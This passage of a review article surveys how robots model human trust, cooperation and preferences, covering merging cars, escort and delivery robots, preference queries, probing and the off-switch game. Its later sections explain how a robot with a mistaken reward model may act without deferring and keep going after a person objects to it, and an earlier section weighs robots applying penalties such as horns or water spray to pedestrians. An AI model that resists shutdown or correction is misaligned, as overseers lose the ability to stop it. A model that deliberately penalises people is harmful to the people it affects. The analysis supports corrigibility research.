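The modelled robot had no better way to warn someone than dropping things on purpose, because it couldn't speak and had to attempt every object. A real robot could say that it is bad with glasses, or leave the glass on the table. Chen and colleagues answer that a long run of successes may outweigh a warning. For example, they say, Tesla drivers may take their hands off the wheel, despite the company's instructions, because the autopilot has worked well for thousands of miles.

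Their model also uses one number for trust in the whole robot. People may trust an arm with bottles but not with a glass. If so, they might learn little about how it would handle the glass from seeing it drop a bottle.

### Asking for help when trust is low

A robot that is likely to fail can also hand the job over before the person feels they have to step in. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied people who supervised a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. Before each object, the robot chose whether to try alone or ask the person to steer its arm with a joystick. The person could also interrupt an attempt. The human-robot team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the person interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed. The robot's own attempts succeeded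 97 per cent of the time when the way to the object was clear and 75 per cent when there were obstacles.

The model treats trust as either high or low. Using data from 33 people, the researchers estimated that on hard objects a person with high trust lets the robot try 94 per cent of the time, and a person with low trust only 43 per cent. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, trying is therefore worth about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is always worth 1. If b is the robot's belief that trust is high, trying is better when

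1.18b + 0.54(1 − b) > 1

which works out at b > 0.73 with unrounded figures. The full POMDP solution, which also counts the effect of each choice on later trust, has a threshold of about 0.73 as well. Most of the benefit of this policy may therefore come from avoiding interruptions on the present object, with little from building trust for the future.

In a second experiment, 18 people supervised this robot and one that ignored trust. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). People also reported more trust in the robot that asked for help at the right times (p = 0.034). The robot that ignored trust never asked for help, because when the data were averaged, trying a hard object was worth 1.02 points and asking was worth 1. A slightly higher rate of interruption would have made it ask every time, but the experiment did not test such a robot.

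Asking for help with a hard object may also restore lost trust, perhaps because the robot seems careful, but the estimated probability is 0.13 with an uncertainty of 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. Success with a hard object looks more effective, at 0.64, while success with an easy one did not repair trust. The last result fits poorly with the bottles-first strategy, although the two studies modelled trust on different scales and most of the supervisors trusted the robot from the start.

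### Weighing one's own reward against another's

Someone can trust a robot completely and still not make room for it. Psychologists measure how people trade their own benefit against somebody else's with social value orientation (SVO). Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ that sets the weights in a driver's utility:

g = cos(φ) · r_self + sin(φ) · r_other

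An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weights both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other person's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other person's loss.

Suppose a driver can slow down to let a car merge, in which case the driver loses 2 points and the other car gains 3. Slowing down is worth −2 cos(φ) + 3 sin(φ) to the driver, which is positive when φ is more than about 34°. The prosocial driver makes a gap and the egoistic one doesn't, although both understand the situation equally well.

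To estimate the angle, Schwarting and colleagues first learned the rewards from recorded driving by inverse reinforcement learning. They then treated the encounter as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. Each candidate angle leads to a different predicted path, and the closer that path is to what the driver does, the more likely the angle. Suppose an egoistic driver should be 25 metres along the road by now and a prosocial one, who has braked, only 22. If the car is at 22.5 metres and predictions are typically off by a metre, the prosocial angle is about 20 times as likely as the egoistic one.

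The researchers tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model of the other drivers | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Game between egoistic drivers | 5% |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 18% |
| Game with an angle that changes during the encounter | 25% |

Modelling drivers as players in a game helped only slightly until the model allowed them to care about each other. Letting the angle change over time helped further, which makes it hard to read the angle as a personality trait. In one merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic at first, became more prosocial after a few seconds and dropped back, then looked egoistic again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers were also more competitive than those already in the lane (p < 0.002), perhaps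 because their own lane was about to end. As with adaptability, the angle seems to depend on the situation as well as the person. It may also reflect causes unrelated to generosity, such as a driver slowing down because they are looking at a phone.

The estimated angle is useful only while the two vehicles affect each other. In a simulated merge with an altruistic driver, the estimate was inaccurate before the cars competed for the gap, approached the true value of 80° while they competed, and drifted away afterwards. The autonomous driving was also simulated. In one scene, a car waited to turn left while two egoistic drivers passed, then turned when an altruistic one slowed down. The highway data show that using the angle improves prediction, but they don't show that it makes a real car drive better.

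*SocialTraj* (2025), a trajectory predictor for autonomous driving, estimates the angle for surrounding vehicles and assumes that it stays steady over short periods. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) instead gives the vehicle itself an angle between 0° and 90°, so that it yields to pedestrians when necessary. A warehouse robot could use the same formula to decide when to let a picker go first in a narrow aisle, but pickers can easily take advantage of a generous robot if they know its angle.

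### A customer who may wander off

Some people stop cooperating even when they have no conflict of interest with the robot. A visitor who asks a robot for directions in a shopping centre may see something more interesting on the way. Ferrari, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2017), in *Flexible POMDP Framework for Human-Robot Cooperation in Escort Tasks*, point out that members of the public are less committed to a shared task than professional workers, so their escort robot plans for the possibility that its customer will wander off.

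The robot judges a person's commitment by whether they are focused, distracted or lost, how far away they are, and where they are in relation to the robot. It keeps a belief about these signs, and states in which both partners are still pursuing the goal count as cooperative. While the person is in a cooperative state, a task planner guides them to the destination. Otherwise, a separate planner takes over and tries to re-engage them.

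A customer looking away is weak evidence of lost interest, so the robot shouldn't react strongly to one glance. As an illustration, suppose a committed customer is looking away in 20 per cent of checks, and a customer who is losing interest is looking away in 60 per cent. If the robot starts 90 per cent sure that the customer is committed, one glance away lowers this to 75 per cent, two in a row to 50 and three to 25. This calculation treats each glance as independent, which overstates the evidence when several checks catch the customer looking in the same shop window.

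When the customer looks away but remains in view, the robot invites them to keep following. If its cameras lose them, it stops and turns round to search. Dividing the problem between two planners keeps each one small, and a designer can adapt the method to another job by choosing new signs of commitment. The drawback is that the robot can't pursue the task and repair the cooperation at the same time. A single planner could balance the two, for example by slowing the robot a little so that a distracted customer can catch up.

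Ferrari and colleagues tested the plan in simulation, with a user controlling the customer's position and direction, and then demonstrated it on a real robot in their laboratory. The robot's cameras located the person using printed test patterns. The demonstration shows that the system runs, but not whether real customers come back when a robot calls them. Some will have decided to leave, and a robot that keeps inviting them back is treating a change of preference as a lapse of attention.

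### Children who block the robot

Other people obstruct the robot even while giving it their full attention. In *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2015), Nomura, Uratani and colleagues describe children who repeatedly blocked a robot in a shopping mall hallway, insulted it, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Adults also attack robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* mentions hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked thousands of miles with the help of strangers before vandals, apparently adults, attacked it.

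A companion paper by Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, describes a planner that tries to move the robot away before abuse starts. It combines a statistical model of when abuse occurs with a simulation of how people nearby will move, and chooses a route with a lower risk of abuse. In trials in a real mall, the robot suffered less abuse when it used this planner.

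Avoidance protects the robot, but it also lets children drive it away from where it is working. That may be acceptable for a robot that greets shoppers, since it can greet them somewhere else, but a delivery robot with only one corridor to its destination cannot move elsewhere and still make its delivery.

A robot that children want to play with can also respond to abuse by stopping play. In an early test, a shell-covered robot suspended all interaction and hid its head and limbs. Children abused it less and stayed interested, provided it hid for a suitable length of time. This penalty is harmless and immediate, but it works only on people who want something from the robot, so it would not move a commuter standing in its way.

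### The chicken argument

The commuter's case resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied game theory to pedestrians and self-driving cars in 2016. According to UC Santa Cruz, his model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity because the cars are designed to avoid risk. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that stepping out in front of a human driver is risky because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car will be neither, so a pedestrian can safely step out as long as the car has room to brake.

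Anyone who knows that a robot will never risk contact can stop it by stepping in front of it. Suppose a delivery robot loses 10 seconds each time this happens. If 180 people an hour do it, the robot spends half its time waiting, and with 360 it stops altogether. Cautious predictions also make robots freeze in crowds, but people can stop this robot even if its predictions are perfect.

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) turned the argument into a model called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point along a grid, and on each turn both simultaneously choose whether to move one square or two. Slowing down takes extra time, but arriving together causes a crash, which is far worse. The value of each position depends on the positions that could follow, so the calculation starts from the possible endings and works backwards.

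When a vehicle and a pedestrian can signal only by moving, each side's best strategy includes a small chance of not yielding, so there is an even smaller chance that neither yields and they collide. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call this possibility a credible threat, which persuades some pedestrians to wait. If a crash would hurt one side more, that side yields more often. A vehicle with no chance of hitting anyone poses no threat, and pedestrians in the model never need to wait for it.

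Millard-Ball's result and the Sequential Chicken solution are theoretical, but Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video analysis which indicate that pedestrians may exploit a vehicle once they understand that it always stops. Similarly, in the hallway experiment described earlier, people who had seen the robot give way over the table seldom made room for it afterwards. These findings do not show that obstruction would halt a real service. Many people let others pass even when they have nothing to gain by it, and estimates of social value orientation measure this tendency.

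How much people want to avoid a collision also depends heavily on the setting. When Camara and Fox tracked pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory, the participants behaved as though a collision were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. They were in a safe room with researchers watching, and seem to have treated the task as a competition. In virtual reality, with a simulated vehicle approaching, people behaved as though almost no amount of saved time could justify a crash.

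### Small costs instead of collisions

Nobody wants robots that occasionally hit people, and Camara and Fox call that solution unethical. They argue that the same mathematics works with milder penalties if the vehicle applies them more often. Suppose stepping in front of a robot saves someone T seconds, and a penalty is as unpleasant for them as losing C seconds. If the robot applies it with probability p, a purely self-interested person will wait when p × C > T. For T = 10 and some illustrative values of C:

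| Penalty | Equivalent loss of time | How often the robot must apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 100,000 s | More than once in 10,000 times |
| Loud horn at close range | 40 s | More than once in 4 times |
| Slight discomfort | 5 s | Even every time is not enough |

If people mind a penalty less than waiting, it can't deter them, however often it is applied. The designer therefore has to know how much people mind each penalty, and there is little evidence on this.

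Camara and Fox favour making pedestrians give way through the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, including a social zone from 1.2 to 3.6 metres away. Camara and Fox calculated the distances at which a pedestrian can no longer get out of a vehicle's way but the vehicle can still brake, so the pedestrian has to trust it. For a vehicle at walking speed, this range matches Hall's social zone to within 4 per cent. This supports their account of why people feel uneasy at that distance, but it doesn't show that the unease makes people give way. The unease might also fade once people learn that the robot always brakes in time. The team built OpenPodcar, a self-driving vehicle based on a mobility scooter, to test such ideas outdoors, and they list larger experiments with it as future work.

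Other proposals include sounding a horn, spraying water and showing pictures of offenders on a screen. Human drivers already use horns against people who block them. Camara and Fox mention reports that the Chinese city of Shenzhen has publicly displayed pictures of jaywalkers and that authorities in Hubei province have sprayed jaywalkers with water. These reports show that authorities have tried both penalties, but not whether they work or how people would react if a robot applied them.

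Signals are gentler, and clear ones prevent stand-offs caused by confusion. In the virtual reality experiments, participants preferred a vehicle that decided quickly. Recordings of real road crossings also suggested that a vehicle should drive on as normal until it has seen 7 to 10 informative features of a pedestrian's behaviour, such as a turn of the head or a step into the road, and then begin to negotiate. But a signal gives self-interested people no reason to wait if they know the robot will stop anyway.

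Penalties also raise a legal problem. Engineers normally have a duty to keep the public safe, and Camara and Fox find almost no precedent for a system that deliberately harms people, even slightly. If a programmed threat led to a death, a court might treat it as premeditated. The status of smaller harms is unclear. The closest comparison Camara and Fox offer is Facebook, which was criticised in 2014 for showing some users sad news stories as an experiment. Data protection law would apply if the penalty were tailored to the individual, and tailoring it to age or gender could be discriminatory.

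A workplace can avoid much of this, because the robot does not have to penalise people itself. The site can mark a lane in which the robot has right of way but still stops every time someone blocks it, and a supervisor can speak to anyone who keeps doing so.

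## Asking, probing and deferring to the person

A robot that only watches people has to wait until they do something that reveals their preferences, competence or willingness to cooperate. It could instead ask a question, make a move that prompts an informative response (a probe), or propose an action and let the person veto it. These methods take up the person's time or attention, and a probe may put them at risk. The robot therefore needs a way to judge whether what it would learn is worth the interruption or risk.

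### What an answer is worth

Decision theory values a question by how much the answer improves the robot's choice:

VOI = Σ_y P(y) · max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)]

VOI stands for value of information, y is a possible answer, and U(a) is the payoff of action a. The first term is the average payoff if the robot hears the answer before choosing, and the second is the highest average payoff it can get without asking. The robot should ask when the difference is greater than the penalty for interrupting. In the earlier bench example, where asking carried a 2-point penalty, the answer was worth about 12 points after the person had left the heavy part untouched, but only 1.6 after they had dropped it.

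An answer has no value if it can't change what the robot does, however informative it is. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the person wants clips rather than screws. Bringing the right tray scores 10 points and bringing the wrong one loses 10, so the robot can expect 6 points if it brings the clips without asking. The workshop is noisy, and the robot hears answers correctly only 80 per cent of the time. If it hears "clips", the probability that the person wants clips rises to 94 per cent. If it hears "screws", the probability falls to 50 per cent, and bringing the clips is still as good as bringing the screws. Neither answer gives the robot a reason to change its choice, so the question has no value even if there is no penalty for asking. With 95 per cent accuracy, the robot could expect 9 points by following the answer it heard, so the question would be worth 3 points.

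### Asking only about what could change the plan

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, apply this idea to a search-and-rescue drone that takes spoken instructions. A language model first estimates how likely each object in view is to be the intended target. If several are likely enough, the drone compares their sizes or distances, or asks the operator. It then searches for routes, noting which uncertain obstacles it would have to pass through on each one, and stops considering obstacles that don't affect the choice of route.

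The drone chooses its remaining questions by minimising

V(s) = min_U [λ₁ + |U| λ₂ + E V(s′)]

Here s is the drone's current information about the obstacles, U is the set of obstacles it asks about next, and s′ is its information after the answer. Interrupting the person adds a penalty of λ₁, and each obstacle in the question adds λ₂. The researchers set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1. V is zero once only one route fits the drone's information.

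Suppose the drone can take a short cut only if it can pass both a fire and a net. It has a 5 per cent chance of being able to pass the fire and a 50 per cent chance for the net. Asking about the net first costs 11, and half the time the drone must then ask about the fire too, so the expected cost is 16.5. Asking about both at once costs 12. Asking about the fire first has an expected cost of only 11.55, because the fire nearly always blocks the way and the drone then has no need to ask about the net.

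| | Asks nothing | Asks about everything | Asks about what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simple simulated tasks | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Success in complex simulated tasks | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Success with a real drone | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions per command with a real drone | 0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The drone that didn't ask questions failed mainly because it guessed. When told to fetch medicine from "the box", it flew to the nearest box, which was only an obstacle. The success rates for the real drone come from one flight for each of three commands, so the simulations, which ran 25 scenarios five times each, are stronger evidence.

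This method is narrower than the value-of-information rule. The drone keeps asking until only one route is possible, even if the candidate routes differ by a metre and the question is more trouble than the detour. The researchers chose the penalties of 10 and 1 themselves rather than measuring how much operators mind being interrupted. Someone holding a part in place with both hands may mind much more than someone waiting for the next job.

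### Choosing between two motions

Some preferences are hard to put into words. Few people could say how many extra seconds a robot should take to keep a cup of coffee 10 cm further from a laptop, but people can watch two motions and pick the one they prefer. In a preference query, the robot shows a person two motions and uses their choice to estimate the weights w in a reward function R = w · Φ, where Φ lists features of the motion such as its length and its distance from people. The robot calculates the likelihood of each choice using the noisily rational model.

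The robot asks the person to choose between the two motions whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty, measured in bits of entropy. Suppose a person is equally likely to care mostly about speed or mostly about distance, and picks the motion that suits them 95 per cent of the time. Comparing a fast, close motion with a slow, distant one reduces the robot's uncertainty by about 0.71 bits on average. The robot would learn nothing from comparing a fast, distant motion with a slow, close one, because both types of person would prefer the first.

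Finding informative pairs is difficult if the robot can only choose from random motions in one setting. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws several sets of weights from the robot's belief and plans the best motion under each set. It also searches for imagined settings, such as a different arrangement of objects on a table, in which these motions differ most. In a study, 25 people each answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The scores below are median correlations between the learned reward and the true one.

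| Method | Carrying coffee over a table | Delivering food by road |
|---|---|---|
| Planned motions in chosen settings (CRED) | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random motions in random settings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Motions based on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of these differences were significant except the one between CRED and random motions in the coffee task. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. They were told what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the study doesn't show how well the method would uncover their own preferences.

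Queries can also repair gaps in earlier teaching. Someone demonstrating how to carry a knife through a kitchen may steer carefully around the stove but forget about the people nearby. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a method that detects which features a demonstration neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing queries targets them. The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about.

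In simulation, the revised starting belief gave 13 per cent more reward than the standard method after five queries. In a study with 12 people, the revised belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and the two together did better than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). The robot in this study had correct information about which features the teaching had missed, but a real robot could misidentify them. Explanations made the queries easier to answer, but one participant wasn't sure how much the named feature should count against the others. Similarly, in simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, queries with explanations first improved the learned reward and then made it worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

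### What safe motions leave out

Merker and colleagues showed the motions in simulation because it would be unsafe for a real robot to perform arbitrary ones. A safety filter would remove the danger, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour. If the filter keeps the arm at least 50 cm from the person, the robot can learn whether they prefer 80 cm to 50 cm, but not how much worse 5 cm would be. It has to extrapolate, and it may treat a near miss as only slightly worse than an ordinary pass.

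The evidence for this warning comes from *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which tested three general-purpose models that score videos of robots at work. The models had learned mainly from successful behaviour. On simple tasks such as picking up an object, they ranked 72 to 77 per cent of pairs of videos in the same order as human evaluators. On tasks with tools, the figure was 52 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the robot had been told to avoid, and all three models kept raising the robot's score.

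The tool tasks were also harder to judge, so these figures alone don't prove that a lack of failures in the training data caused the errors. Tian and colleagues gave one of the models real videos of failures as examples, and its scores moved closer to people's preferences, which lends that explanation some support. The evidence is indirect, because their models learned from large collections of video and not from one person's answers to filtered queries. Simulation avoids the problem if people react to a near miss on a screen as they would to a real one, but the laboratory studies of people's willingness to risk a collision suggest that they may not.

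### Acting in order to learn

A driver in the next lane can't answer questions, and a fitter wearing ear defenders may not hear them, but a robot can still learn something by moving and watching the response. Control engineers call this dual control when the planner accounts for an action's effect on both the world and what the robot will know later. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) distinguishes two ways to plan for it. An explicit method adds a bonus to the reward for reducing uncertainty, such as λ[H(b) − H(b′)], where H is the entropy of the belief. An implicit method instead works out what the robot would do after each possible response, so a probe has value only through the better decisions that follow, as in the POMDP value equation.

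Suppose a robot arm has to carry a part past somebody who is equally likely to step back or stay put. Going straight scores 10 if they step back and loses 10 if they don't, while going round scores 5. The arm could first probe by edging forward, which loses 1 point, and the person's reaction would correctly predict what they do 90 per cent of the time. After a good sign, going straight scores 8 on average. After a bad one, the arm goes round and scores 5. The average is 6.5, or 5.5 after subtracting the point for the probe, so edging forward first is slightly better than going round at once.

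If going round were worth 9 points, the arm would take that route whatever the person did, so the probe would be pointless. An implicit planner would skip it, but an explicit planner with a bonus of 5 points per bit would still probe, because the person's reaction removes about half a bit of uncertainty, which earns 2.7 points, while the probe loses only 1. A smaller bonus would prevent this but might also make the robot miss useful probes.

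Hu and Fisac approximate the implicit method with a tree. Each branch represents one possible combination of the person's hidden state and next response, and the robot updates its belief along the branch. The number of branches grows exponentially, so the tree stops splitting after a few steps, and the planner assumes the robot learns nothing more after that.

In simulation, the planner controlled a car overtaking a driver who might be distracted and might prefer either lane. It balanced efficient driving and avoiding collisions better than three planners that didn't probe. An explicit planner also had few collisions but drove less efficiently. In one run, the probing car approached along the middle of the road, which helped it discover which lane the driver wanted. When the driver's preference changed, it swerved clear, while all the planners that didn't probe crashed. In another run, it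 overtook in 6 seconds, while a car whose planner never discovered that the driver was willing to make room was still behind after 10.

The simulated drivers followed a game-theoretic model, and real drivers may react less predictably to a car in the middle of the road. The planner was also too slow to run live on the study's computer. It took about 0.48 seconds to plan each 0.2-second step with one person present, and about 4 seconds with three.

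### When the probe is the danger

Hu and Fisac report that their planner's collision rate stayed below 15 per cent even with its least cautious settings. That was better than the planners it was compared with, but far too high for a real road or workshop. Probing gives the robot better information, but the probe itself may still be unsafe. In the arm example, edging forward scored half a point more than going round. A 1 per cent chance of an injury scored at −100 would lower its expected score by one point, making it worse than going round.

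A probe may be most dangerous for the people it is meant to identify. Suppose a car edges into a lane to find out whether the driver behind is paying attention. An attentive driver brakes, and the car learns that it can go. A distracted driver carries on, and by the time the car detects this, it is already partly in their way. A driver who has noticed the car but refuses to yield also carries on, so the car can't tell refusal from distraction without edging further in, which is even more dangerous.

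A robot should choose probes that do no harm if the person fails to respond. A car can signal and move towards the edge of its own lane, and a robot arm can start its reach from far enough away that it can still stop. Hu and Fisac relied on a penalty for collisions, which discourages them but does not rule them out. They suggest adding a limit on the probability of collision, or a safety filter that overrides the planner however informative a probe would be.

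### Steering towards a revealing choice

Probes need not involve any contest over space. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that gets a cook to reveal a recipe by helping with it. The robot looks for critical decision points, which are states where different goals call for different next actions. To find them, it scores each state s by how much the goals disagree:

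M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i is the probability distribution over the person's next action if they have goal i, and D measures the difference between two distributions. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

A salad and a stew might share several ingredients, including kale. While the kale is on the shelf, a cook making either dish would fetch it, so the score is 0. Once everything is on the worktop, the cook's next action depends more on the dish. If a salad-maker puts the kale in the bowl 90 per cent of the time and a stew-maker puts it in the pan 90 per cent of the time, the score is 0.8 when D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The robot can bring the cook to this choice sooner by fetching the last shared ingredient, which is also useful work.

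The planner looks four moves ahead, alternating between the robot's moves and the cook's, and considers only the five most likely actions at each point. It scores each possible future by whether the robot's actions would suit many recipes and whether the cook's next actions would change the robot's belief about the recipe. The robot then takes the first step towards the highest-scoring future and plans again after the cook responds.

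Simulated cooks and robots made 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted a move.

| Method | Extra steps per recipe |
|---|---|
| Steers towards critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Maximises information gained | 7.02 |
| Uses critical decision points but ignores earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Updates its belief without steering | 11.0 |

The robot that maximised information fetched ingredients such as onions early to narrow down the recipe, and many of them were useless. The third method did badly because the basic score gives every pair of goals equal weight, including goals that the cook's earlier actions have already ruled out. Two demonstrations with a real robot and a member of the research team gave similar results. The steering robot caused one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, compared with seven to ten for the other methods.

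The second test was a game of hide-and-seek, so the other player was trying to avoid the robot. The robot had to work out which of several routes the hider was following. It showed itself briefly to drive the hider towards a place where the routes diverged, then moved out of sight. The hider then returned to the original route, and the direction they took revealed which route it was. In trials with a real robot and a hider that a researcher drove by remote control, the robot took 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer. Heading straight for the hider took 24 steps longer, because the hider kept seeing the robot and dodging.

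Both tests assumed that people make no mistakes and keep the same goal. The cooking task also had strict turns, and nobody could wait or repeat an action, so the cook had to commit to a recipe once the robot had used up the shared steps. A real cook who hasn't decided can stop and think. The robot then has no harmless work left and must wait, ask or guess.

### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

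The cooks in those simulations revealed their goals without meaning to. Real people often want the robot to know what they are after and will go out of their way to show it. An assistance game includes this possibility. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define it as a two-player version of the Markov decision process, with a set of possible goals θ, a starting distribution over states and goals, and a reward function

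R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. They look for the pair of policies that gives the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

The robot's reward depends on the person's preferences, θ, so the robot gains by learning them. The person also gains by teaching the robot, perhaps by choosing an action that is slightly less efficient but easier to interpret. This makes the robot's task harder in one respect, because an action's meaning now depends on how the person expects the robot to read it. The game can still be converted into a POMDP, but the POMDP is usually too large to solve while the robot is working.

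### The off-switch result

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows that deferring to a person can be the best policy in an assistance game, even if the robot's only objective is to maximise reward. The robot is uncertain about an action's value to the person, U. It can take the action immediately, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows U and judges perfectly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it otherwise, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

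For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its expected value is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so the robot never does worse on average by deferring. It does strictly better if it gives the action some chance of being good and some chance of being bad. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing from deferring.

People don't judge perfectly, and this changes the result. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so acting at once yields 2. The person judges rightly with probability q. They allow a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring yields

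0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

Deferring is worth 10q − 4, or 6 if the person's judgement is perfect. Acting is worth 2, so deferring is better only if q exceeds 0.6, the robot's own probability that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that already favours acting should defer only to someone whose reliability exceeds its own confidence that the action is good. The same condition applied in the noisy workshop, where answers that were 80 per cent reliable could not help a robot that was already 80 per cent sure.

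Unequal stakes change the threshold. If the bad outcome were an injury worth −100, acting would yield −34, so the robot should never act unprompted. Deferring would yield 46q − 40, which is better than switching off only if q exceeds about 0.87. The robot should therefore not offer to make such a move if the person approving it can't see the danger clearly.

The value of q is a form of competence, but it is hard to estimate by counting successes and failures, because the robot only finds out whether an action was a good idea if the person allows it. The robot never learns whether a veto was right, so an overcautious person and a wise one may have identical records.

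### Obeying people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot one order after another and sometimes asks for the wrong thing. It proves that if the person were perfectly rational, the robot could do no better than obey. If the person makes mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences from all their orders can do better than one that carries out each order literally. For example, if a fitter has asked for short screws 20 times for the same joint and then asks for long ones, such a robot may conclude that the fitter misspoke.

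The advantage depends on the robot having the right model of what the person cares about. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was less harmful because it made the robot more obedient. For example, the fitter may want the long screws because today's panel is thicker, but a robot whose model has no feature for thickness will treat the order as a mistake.

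Milli and colleagues suggest detecting some of these errors by checking whether the robot disobeys from the outset. A robot that has seen only one or two orders has little evidence for overruling a person, so if it disobeys that early, its model is probably wrong. They conclude that robots should use some judgement about orders but err on the side of obedience.

### When the reward model is wrong

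The off-switch result has the same weakness. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018; CIRL is an older name for assistance games), Ryan Carey constructs cases in which an error in the robot's reward model removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. The robot defers because the person's decision is evidence about the reward. If the error makes the robot confident in a wrong estimate of the reward, the person's decision does little to change that estimate.

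Suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure that helping somebody with a lift is worth +10 rather than −10, because its model leaves out their sore shoulder. It also believes that they judge correctly 90 per cent of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 8.9 for deferring, so it acts without consulting them. If they object, it updates its belief but is still 92 per cent sure that the lift is a good idea, so it has reason to continue. After the same objection, a robot that started out 60 per cent sure would be only 14 per cent sure and would stop.

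More observation won't necessarily help, because a robot can become more confident in its conclusions even if its model leaves out what matters. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works correctly. One such system is a stop button that cuts the power to a robot arm. It works whatever the arm's reward model contains, although it can't redirect the arm.

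### Robots that people can redirect

A person also needs to be able to steer the robot towards a different goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that an ordinary goal-inferring robot can make this impossible, even when there are only two possible goals and the robot's list of them is correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

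Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts with a belief of only 0.2 in A. The person puts a block at the side. Someone building A would always do this, and someone building B would do it half the time, so the belief in A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its block on top, which completes B. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of B and completed it by putting its own block at the side. No move by the person can produce A whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, even if the robot models the person as more rational.

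The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that the person is trying to be understood. A person who wants B and expects an ordinary goal-inferring robot would put their block on top, because that removes all doubt and both moves are equally good steps towards B. The robot therefore treats a block at the side as a signal for A, and completes A by putting its own block at the side, whatever its initial belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal that doesn't hinder progress towards it, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies. The calculation grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player.

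The method can backfire if people don't know that they are signalling. Suppose 20 per cent of people want A and the rest want B, and those who want B place their block at random. The ordinary robot always builds B, so it is wrong for 20 per cent of people. The new robot builds A whenever it sees a block at the side, so it is wrong for half of those who want B, which is 40 per cent of all people. People could learn the convention after a few mistakes, but those who want A could never learn to redirect the ordinary robot. The paper tests the method only by calculation on the block example, so it doesn't show how quickly real people would discover the signals. Many jobs also lack a separate signal for every goal, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave those cases to future work.

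## Keeping motion safe when predictions of the person may be wrong

Any of the estimates described so far can be wrong, and a robot that acts on a wrong one can injure someone. Factories therefore protect people with rules about distance, speed and force, which apply whatever the person intends. Predictions can allow less restrictive rules, but people still need protection when a prediction is wrong.

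### Keeping a safe distance

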